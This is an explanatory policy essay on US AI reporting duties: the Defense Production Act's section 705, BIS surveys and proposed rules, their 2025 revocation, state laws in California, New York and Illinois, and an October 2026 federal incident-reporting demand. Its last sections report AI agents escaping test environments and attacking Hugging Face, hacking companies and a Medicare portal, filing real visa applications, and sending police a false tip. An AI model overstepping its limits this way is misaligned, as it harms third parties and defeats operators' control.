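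Companies have to answer, and anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, jailed for up to a year, or both, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4555*. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. The maximum fine is less than 0.01% of the cost of a training run that uses $130 million of computing. The threat of jail probably matters more, as does the damage a criminal conviction would do to a company that sells to the government.

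An official who willfully discloses confidential answers faces the same penalties. Answers are confidential if the president considers them so or the company asks to keep them confidential. FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4555* allows the president to lift this protection when secrecy would harm national defense. If a report showed that terrorists could use a model to make a pathogen, the president might therefore warn the public, even if the developer objected.

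The statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4555*, also requires the president to issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after someone with authority has defined the inquiry's scope and purpose, and only if no other agency already has adequate data.

### The government's argument

The executive order presented the reports as a response to the dangers of AI, but BIS had to connect them to national defense as the Act defines it. Its September 2024 Federal Register notice starts with products the military already buys. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI to improve their equipment's accuracy, makers of satellites and radar use it to remove noise from signals, and cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks faster. BIS argued that dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products, and that foreign governments and industries were already working to use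 such models for defense. It reasoned that American defense suppliers would need the models too, so the government had to be ready to make sure suppliers could get them.

BIS then gave a reason for each type of question. Officials would use the number of companies developing these models, or owning the hardware to do so, to judge whether they needed to stimulate development. Test results would show whether a model was reliable enough for equipment whose failure could kill someone. Descriptions of cybersecurity would show which models an enemy could disable or manipulate. The government would use information about dangerous capabilities to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used the models to develop weapons.

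Most of this fits the Act well. A government that is allowed to spend money to expand the supply of a military product can reasonably ask who makes it and whether it works. The last reason is weaker, because testing a model for biological weapons risks does little to show whether a tank manufacturer can use it. BIS answered that the results would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract the danger.

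BIS could have found firmer support for these questions in the second sentence of the Act's definition of national defense, which adds emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It quoted only the first sentence. As Morrison Foerster noted, emergency preparedness includes measures to prepare for a hazard to the civilian population. Advance warning that a model could help people make a biological weapon or attack a power grid fits emergency preparedness and infrastructure protection better than military production.

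BIS's stated reasons differed from other officials' public statements, which might have weakened the government's case in court. Ben Buchanan of the White House, for instance, had said the aim was to know that AI systems were safe before their release. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. A company could have argued that the department's stated reason was again not its real one. BIS would have had a better answer this time, because the military uses AI and needs to know whether it is reliable.

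### The argument from the Act's purpose

Morrison Foerster asked within weeks of Biden's order whether the required disclosures fell within the Act's definition of national defense, and left the question open. Mehra argues that they did not. In Mehra's reading, the president's discretion under section 705 covers only information needed to administer the Act, and the Act exists to keep critical goods and services available for defense. Past presidents used it for physical goods and urgent shortages. Eisenhower expanded the mining of minerals for the national stockpile, Ford sped up construction of the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump ordered ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mehra adds that AI was not in short supply, since the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order.

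In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes the Act more broadly, describing it as a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

The history weakens the legal case for the reports less than it appears to. Mehra's examples mostly involve the power to direct production or pay for it, while section 705 is a power to ask questions. BIS's ordinary surveys are a closer comparison, and BIS routinely uses them to ask companies about research and technology as well as shortages. Congress specifically approved such studies in 2003. Officials may also need to ask questions to find out whether a shortage is coming.

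Mehra also gives an incomplete account of the order's purpose. Mehra says the reporting requirements rest on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias, but the quoted passages come from the order's opening sections, which introduce a long document on many subjects. The reporting section deals with model theft, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Mehra does not address the military argument that BIS had published four months earlier.

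Mehra argues that a presidential order needs a clear "nexus", or connection, to the purposes of the statute behind it, and relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about President Clinton's order on government contractors. The principle is reasonable, but the case is weak support for striking down the AI reporting requirement, because the court rejected Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law.

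Mehra also concedes that section 705's "broad language" would give the president significant discretion to require reports from AI developers. The brief even suggests that courts would probably defer to an order from President Trump requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Such an order would overlap heavily with Biden's. If it would be lawful, the main defect in the 2023 duty was the White House's explanation for it, which BIS had largely corrected by September 2024.

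### Major questions and compelled speech

Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court looks for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court applied the doctrine to a climate plan that would have shifted much of the country's electricity generation away from coal.

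The AI reporting requirement was far smaller, affecting at most 15 companies by BIS's estimate. Mehra admits that specific cost figures were not readily available, and cites the 694 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2024 as a sign of AI's political importance. AI regulation in general may well be a major question, but companies only had to provide information, and section 705 expressly allows the president to require reports. The doctrine would have been a much more serious obstacle if Biden had used the DPA to require licenses.

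A company could also have argued that the reports violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In September 2024, a week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that part of a California law probably violated the amendment. The law required social media companies to report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court saw these requirements as demands for opinions on controversial subjects.

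BIS mostly wanted facts, such as who held the model weights and how a model had performed in a test. Its reports would have been confidential, while California published the ones it received. Courts have generally let governments require businesses to report facts, so a challenge to most of BIS's questions would probably have failed. A question that asked a company to judge how dangerous its own model was would have been more vulnerable.

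### A survey or a regulation?

The January 2024 survey resembled BIS's usual work, since BIS chose a group of companies and sent them questions. The proposed rule went further by creating a permanent quarterly reporting duty. BIS would have sent its exact questions only after a company filed a notice, so the public would have had no chance to comment on them first.

BIS also planned to collect the answers under an approval it already had for industry surveys. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before sending questionnaires to the public. The government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire that lacks a valid approval number. BIS wrote that an extra 5,000 hours of work a year did not require it to change the burden estimate in its existing approval. A company unwilling to answer could have argued that a permanent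 program needed its own approval.

The wording of section 705 again helps the government. It lets the president act "by regulation" and require companies to keep records, which suggests the power can support a continuing duty to report as well as a single survey. BIS described the program as an "ongoing assessment of the AI industry", which fits the 2003 sentence on industry studies.

The requirement to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance is harder to satisfy, because a request for "other information" about safety or risks to national security has almost no boundaries. BIS could have reduced the problem by publishing its questions and explaining how each one related to defense. Limiting how it used the answers, as OpenAI requested, would have had a similar effect, because the purpose OpenAI suggested was close to the Act's own.

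### Why the dispute never reached a court

A company could have sued over the January 2024 survey, or refused to answer and defended itself if the government prosecuted. No company is publicly known to have done either. The leading developers had already promised to share some of this information voluntarily, and answering was little burden for them. A lawsuit would also have made it public that a company was refusing to show the government its safety tests.

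The September rule was harder to challenge because it was only a proposal, and courts generally wait to review a rule until the agency has finished it. The question was still undecided when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Mehra's brief, published that month, treats court review as a future possibility.

### Why the duty stopped at reporting

Section 705 largely explains why the 2023 duty was limited to reporting. The section lets officials collect information but not forbid a training run, delay a release or set a minimum level of security. Its penalties for companies apply only to withholding information.

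The rest of the Act would not have filled this gap. Title I lets the government require companies to fill its orders first, and Title III lets it pay for more production. Both help the government get more of something, so an administration that wanted to stop an American company from releasing its own model would have needed a different law.

It is less clear whether BIS could have used section 705 to order new tests. A power to obtain information naturally covers results that a company already has, but making the company run an experiment to produce new information is a bigger step. The order's interim requirement covered only tests that a company had conducted. Mehra's brief lists requiring developers to evaluate their models, and train them to counter hostile uses of AI, among the presidential measures that could be lawful under the Act, but does not identify a section that would authorize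 this.

However, Section 705 allows inspections and sworn testimony, so BIS could have checked what companies told it by visiting a data center or questioning a safety researcher under oath. Palisade Research's proposal for quarterly interviews with employees would probably not have needed a new statute. Neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for inspections or interviews.

### Is section 705 still in force?

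Section 705 was in force in early December 2026, but most of the Act was due to expire on December 11. Since 1950 Congress has renewed expiring parts of the Act at least 53 times, sometimes for several years and sometimes for a few months. The Act remained in force the whole time Biden's order was in effect.

The Act lapsed in October 2025. On November 12, President Trump signed a funding law that revived it until January 30, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025) describes that law. In December 2025, the annual defense bill extended the Act to September 30, 2026.

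Congress extended the DPA again in another temporary funding law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains the provision that moves the expiration date to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2. Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reported that Trump used the DPA the following month to increase oil production.

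Another lapse might not end the power to collect information immediately. Section 705 is not one of the four sections of the Act that never expire, but the U.S. Code gives the president this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". On that wording, BIS could have sent surveys even during the 2025 lapse, and could keep sending them until December 2028 if the Act expired on December 11, 2026. The power would be weaker, though, because officials may collect only what they need to enforce or administer the Act, and little would be left to administer once most of it had expired.

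A House bill would extend the Act for longer. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the version that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026. That version would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000, and raise the maximum fine for disclosing confidential answers by the same amount. As of mid-August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

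The bill would let the president use Title I to give government orders priority only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This restriction would not apply to section 705. The Congressional Research Service describes only one new limit on collecting information, a ban on using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information. That ban would hardly affect questions about training plans, model weights or safety tests.

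The overview mentions no limit on using section 705 for AI. The bill would create a subcommittee to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect activities essential to national defense. It would also add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, which would strengthen the legal case for asking whether a model could help someone cause an epidemic.

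## What was cancelled in 2025, and what remained?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction that had made AI developers report. He left in place the Commerce Department's power to question companies under the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order by President Obama. The department's two unfinished rules stalled, but it is not known to have formally withdrawn either.

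### The two orders of January 2025

Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked 78 of the Biden administration's actions in one list. The AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justifies the whole list by criticizing diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, without mentioning AI.

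Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which refers to Biden's order as already "revoked". Trump's order directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose doing so. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant companies whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime. The White House is not known to have published the results of the review.

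Some law firms' notes wrongly attribute the revocation to the January 23 order, Order 14179. Trump later did the same in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that he had "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Order 14179. But he had given the correct order number in a March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, which the government printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The mistake is understandable because the January 23 order is the one that explains Trump's objections to Biden's AI policy.

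### The fate of each instrument

| Instrument | Before January 20, 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | In force | Revoked on January 20 |
| BIS's survey of January 2024 | Deadline for answers long past | No known cancellation or repeat |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed, with comments closed since October 2024 | Still on the government's list of planned rules in September 2025; no known withdrawal notice |
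| Cloud-provider rule | Proposed, with comments closed since April 2024 | No longer among BIS's listed proposed and final rules in September 2025; no known withdrawal notice |

The January 2024 survey was mostly over by the time Trump took office, since the deadline for answers had passed almost a year earlier. The revocation removed the order's requirement for information "on an ongoing basis", which would have justified further surveys.

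BIS could still send AI developers a survey. Order 14148 revoked only actions dated January 20, 2021 or later, so Obama's 2012 delegation of the survey power remained in effect. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 still lists surveys of defense-related industry among the programs BIS runs. BIS is not known to have used these surveys to question AI developers since the revocation.

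Officials have not publicly explained what happened to the answers BIS collected in 2024. The Defense Production Act itself protects confidential answers, so the revocation did not make them public. BIS probably still has them, because federal agencies generally need approval from the National Archives to destroy records. It is not known whether anyone in the new administration has read them. They would be of limited use now, since they describe companies' plans and security from early 2024.

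The fate of the two proposed rules is harder to establish. The best public evidence is the Unified Agenda, a list of rules that federal agencies are working on. At the end of 2024, both AI rules were at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), meaning the department planned to finish them next. Trump then froze unfinished rules across the government on his first day in office.

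The Trump administration's first regulatory agenda, published in September 2025, still listed the quarterly reporting rule at the final stage (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025). This was probably an old entry that nobody had removed, rather than a sign that the Commerce Department planned to complete the rule, since Trump had revoked the underlying order more than seven months earlier.

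The next agenda appeared in July 2026 and seems to be the only one for that year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). A withdrawn rule should be listed under "completed" actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the department's 2026 entries and included neither AI rule. But the firm covered only rules that affect international trade, so it could have left out a reporting duty for American developers as out of scope.

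Other official lists also leave unclear whether BIS dropped its AI proposals. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions in fiscal year 2025, and the only one from BIS concerns firearms licenses. That is weak evidence that the AI proposals survived, because dropping a rule that never took effect may not count as deregulation. BIS most likely just stopped working on the quarterly rule. A proposed rule isn't binding, so the department had no need to withdraw it.

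The cloud-provider rule had a stronger legal basis because it also carried out Trump's order of January 2021. Order 14148 left the 2021 order unchanged, and Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. The department could therefore still require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. It would find it harder to make them report customers who train large AI models, because that instruction came from Biden's order.

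The September 2025 agenda did include a proposed rule on cloud computing, but it concerned services supplied by companies controlled by foreign adversaries, while the 2024 proposal concerned foreign customers of American companies.

### The reasons for revocation

The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it called dangerous, harmful to innovation and a vehicle for left-wing ideas. In a fact sheet released with the January 23 order, the White House said Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and threatened American technological leadership. Competition with China was also part of the argument for repeal. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* noted that Trump treated the global race for AI leadership as a national security priority.

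These objections addressed Biden's whole order, which also covered discrimination, immigration, workers and the government's own use of AI. They are much weaker when applied to the reports alone.

The administration is not known to have published an estimate of the reports' cost. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million, less than 1 percent of the computing cost of a single training run large enough to trigger reporting.

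The reports also could not have delayed an American company competing with a Chinese one, because the company did not have to wait for a reply before training or releasing a model. A leak to China was a more realistic danger, but American officials could have used the same reports to identify which companies were vulnerable to Chinese theft.

Trump's January 23 order also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That goal had little to do with the reporting duty, which concerned security and models' dangerous abilities.

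A better argument against the reports is that they could have led to heavier regulation. The White House made a version of this argument in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, which said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Once an agency has records of large training runs and worrying test results, officials and legislators may well want to act on them, so anyone who opposes licensing could reasonably oppose the reports too. But a licensing system would have needed a different legal basis, most likely a new statute.

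### The case for keeping the reports

The Bureau of Industry and Security had justified the quarterly reporting rule on national defense grounds when it announced the rule four months before the revocation.

Some skeptics of AI regulation agreed that the government should have this information. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, argued in *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024) that most proposed AI regulations were ill-conceived or premature. But he supported using the Defense Production Act to require disclosures from the leading developers, and considered a compute threshold a light-touch way to identify them. On this view, a narrow duty on a few companies is an alternative to broadly regulating everyone who uses AI.

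Business lobbies took a similar position in practice. In 2024, the Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked BIS to require fewer reports and better protect the information companies submitted, but they did not ask it to end reporting. Because they expected BIS to finalize the rule, their comments do not show that they would have chosen to keep the requirement.

After the revocation, public defenses of Biden's order often concerned parts other than the reporting requirement. MeriTalk quoted Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that agencies' work under the order had followed bipartisan interest in Congress and largely matched Trump's first-term priorities. She was referring to guidance on adopting AI while protecting people's rights and safety. The developers' reports had fewer likely defenders because they were confidential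 and nobody outside the government could point to anything useful they had revealed.

### What the 2025 Action Plan kept

Order 14179 had called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published it on July 23, 2025. The plan repeats several of the concerns behind Biden's reporting duty, warning that the most capable models may pose national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It recommends that CAISI evaluate models for these risks in partnership with their developers.

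CAISI could already test models from Anthropic and OpenAI under agreements it had signed with them in August 2024. Those agreements depended on the companies' consent, so the revocation did not end them.

Officials can learn more from testing a model themselves than from reading a company's account of its own tests, so the plan offered better information from testing than the 2023 duty had, but only about models whose developers chose to take part. The plan did not restore any duty to report planned training runs, the ownership and protection of model weights, or large computing clusters. It encouraged the government to work with developers on security and to share information about threats, but did not compel companies to answer questions.

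This left officials without a routine way to learn about a developer that did not come forward. Biden's order would have required a company new to the field to report a run of 10^26 operations even if it had no relationship with the government. Under the plan, CAISI would have to hear about the run from the company, the press or intelligence agencies.

Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI kept the voluntary approach and does not require companies to share information about their latest models. Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that he had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier because it could have hurt American competitiveness.

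### Would a final rule have lasted?

BIS took more than ten months to turn Biden's order into a proposed rule. When comments closed on October 11, 2024, the agency had 101 days left before the change of president. It might have finished the rule by then, since only a handful of companies would have been affected and the leading developers did not object in principle.

But Congress could still have struck down a rule finished that late. The fast-track procedure for overturning an outgoing administration's rules reached back to about August 2024, and Republicans controlled both houses in 2025. To avoid that risk, BIS would have had to finish the rule earlier than it actually proposed it.

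If Congress had left a final reporting rule alone, the department could have stopped enforcing it without repealing it. The department did this in May 2025 with Biden's rule on exporting AI chips and model weights, which the law firm Pillsbury described a year later as still legally in effect. A reporting rule could also have remained in effect while BIS collected no reports. Cautious companies might have kept filing, because a later administration might have enforced the rule and federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

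A statute would have been harder to repeal, and it could have set deadlines for collecting the reports and required the department to tell Congress what it learned. A president could still have neglected to enforce it, but Congress would at least have known that the reports had stopped.

The reporting duty is easy to restore as well as to revoke because it rested on an executive order. A future president could direct BIS to survey developers again without new authority from Congress, as long as section 705 is still in force.

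## Which reporting duties have been created since?

States created the next reporting duties. California's law took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois follow at the start of 2027. The three laws mainly cover published safety plans and serious incidents, and they do not restore the 2023 order's requirement to give advance notice of training. In October 2026 the Trump administration also began demanding incident reports from AI companies, but it cited no statute and named no penalty.

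### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

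The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, sorts developers by compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Developers must count operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those from the original training run. Under BIS's proposed rule, they could arguably have treated those stages as separate, smaller runs.

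Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what they do to reduce that risk, how they protect unreleased model weights and how they would respond to an incident. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

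Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A company below the revenue threshold can limit the report to basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

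Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models (ZwillGen, 2025). The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer tells the office that it will follow another "reasonable schedule". A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. California exempts both kinds of submission from its public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents. BIS never published anything comparable about its 2024 survey.

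Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. A developer commits a violation if it breaks its own published framework, so the law goes a little further than the reporting tier. The state sets no minimum safety standard, but it can hold companies to the standards they have announced. This gives a cautious company some reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

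SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an internal channel for reporting them anonymously. Several commenters asked BIS for something similar in 2024. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state does not rely entirely on companies' own reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on large developers releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Both laws use the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and impose the same basic duty to publish a safety framework.

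New York gives companies less time to report an incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and publish its own annual report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The June version capped these penalties at $10 million and $30 million.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. Like New York's act, it sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Illinois and New York use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks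 and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### What the states learn, compared with the 2023 duty

| | 2023 federal duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planned training run** | Report to the government | No notice | No notice |
| **Security of model weights** | Confidential account of the measures in place | Published description of the company's approach | Published description of the company's approach |
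| **Safety tests** | Confidential results of red-team tests | Published summary of risk assessments | Published summary of risk assessments |
| **Large computing clusters** | Report location and capacity | No report | No report |
| **Incidents** | No express duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $10,000 fine and a year in jail | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

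The most important omission is advance notice. Suppose a large developer begins a training run of 10^27 operations in January, finishes in April and uses the model only for its own research until the end of the year. The 2023 order would have required it to tell the Commerce Department about the plan before training started. California would get its first indication of the model from one of the summaries about internal use, and only if the developer had assessed the model by then. The summary would not have to state how much compute the developer used or when training began. The developer would publish the transparency report when it released the model.

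The state laws also set no lower threshold for biological models. ESM3, the protein model that exceeded the federal biological threshold in 2024, was trained with about one-hundredth of the compute needed to meet California's threshold.

The same compute threshold also leaves gaps in reporting on general models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, but California would still require a framework from the company if it has trained even one model above the threshold, as it probably has. The state would not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, or a report of an incident that model caused. SB 53 only encourages companies to report incidents involving these smaller models.

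In other respects the states get more than the federal government did, because they get published frameworks that outsiders can check, while the 2024 federal reports were confidential. But the federal government asked for details that no company would publish, such as exactly who held its model weights, and it asked early enough to raise concerns before a model existed.

### Incidents that no state law covers

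California recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

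Under SB 53, deception by a model can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but not if it occurs during a test designed to provoke it. The rule on stolen model weights is surprisingly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft unless it led to death or injury.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI published its own account anyway and let an outside organization investigate.

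Companies have handled other episodes less openly. Fischer and Presta describe an OpenAI agent that breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No breakout so far has clearly met the definition the three states share.

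Narrow definitions of an incident are a serious weakness in these laws, because covering incidents is their main advantage over the 2023 duty. A regulator who hears only about deaths and catastrophes misses the failures that might have warned of them. GovAI recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, order independent investigations of serious incidents, and specify which records developers must preserve. Broader definitions would produce more reports, many of them trivial, so a state would need staff who could sort them.

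The European Union's definition has a similar problem, but the EU has an agency that can respond to an inadequate report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, although Fischer and Presta note that it is still unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report the attack.

### The federal demand of October 2026

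Axios reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration's new voluntary framework for advanced models also gave companies no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents that models cause before release (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*).

The administration changed its tone on October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, one of the company's test models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false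 tip about a homicide.

The response came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had set up in late September. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the full statement. It demanded that all "SI companies", the administration's term for AI developers, do the following:

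- disclose incidents involving their models immediately
- repair the harm and compensate for any damage
- cooperate with federal and state law enforcement
- adopt safeguards against a repetition

The task force's leaders said the notification and remediation process "is not optional." They called it "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate delay.

The demand is in some ways broader than any of the state laws. It has no compute trigger, revenue test or requirement that anyone be hurt, so it would cover the visa applications. It is also much less exact. It does not define an incident, and "immediately" could mean after the event, after its discovery or after the company finishes its own investigation. In the Philadelphia case, the model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October. A company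 that does not monitor its models well can report within an hour of discovering an incident and still be months late.

### The missing legal basis

The task force's statement cites no statute. It rests on the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and citizens, and on a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading laboratories. Stan (2026) observed in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

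The memorandum is presumably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) says it does not create legally binding rules. Trump has called it "morally binding". Even if the accord were a contract, it could not bind companies that never signed it, yet the task force addressed its demand to all of them.

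Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that did not report. Ignoring the demand would probably not have broken any law by itself. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta still wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

The government could also pressure companies in other ways. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. The commission might bring a case against a company that publicly promised safety controls and then hid their failure. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, describes an administration that has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But the main federal law on hacking requires proof that someone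 intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is hard to show when a model acted on its own.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act would have given the demand a firmer basis. BIS could survey developers about incidents, as it surveyed them about training in 2024, and it could easily connect models that break into computer systems to national defense. The administration has not explained why it relied on a statement instead. It may have wanted to avoid reviving a tool that Trump had criticized, or to respond the same day.

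### What the task force has done since

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. It must work out how the government should handle the technology within 120 days of that meeting, by mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, as Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

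The definitions came from voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published on October 16 for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. The practices also cover near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one.

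Under this definition, the visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face both look like control incidents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. These requests are a much better guide to what a useful report should contain than the task force's statement, but companies can decline to follow them.

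Companies take a legal risk when they report candidly. Hoefer observes that a good report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. On November 12, the task force discussed ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report. Michael also described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents.

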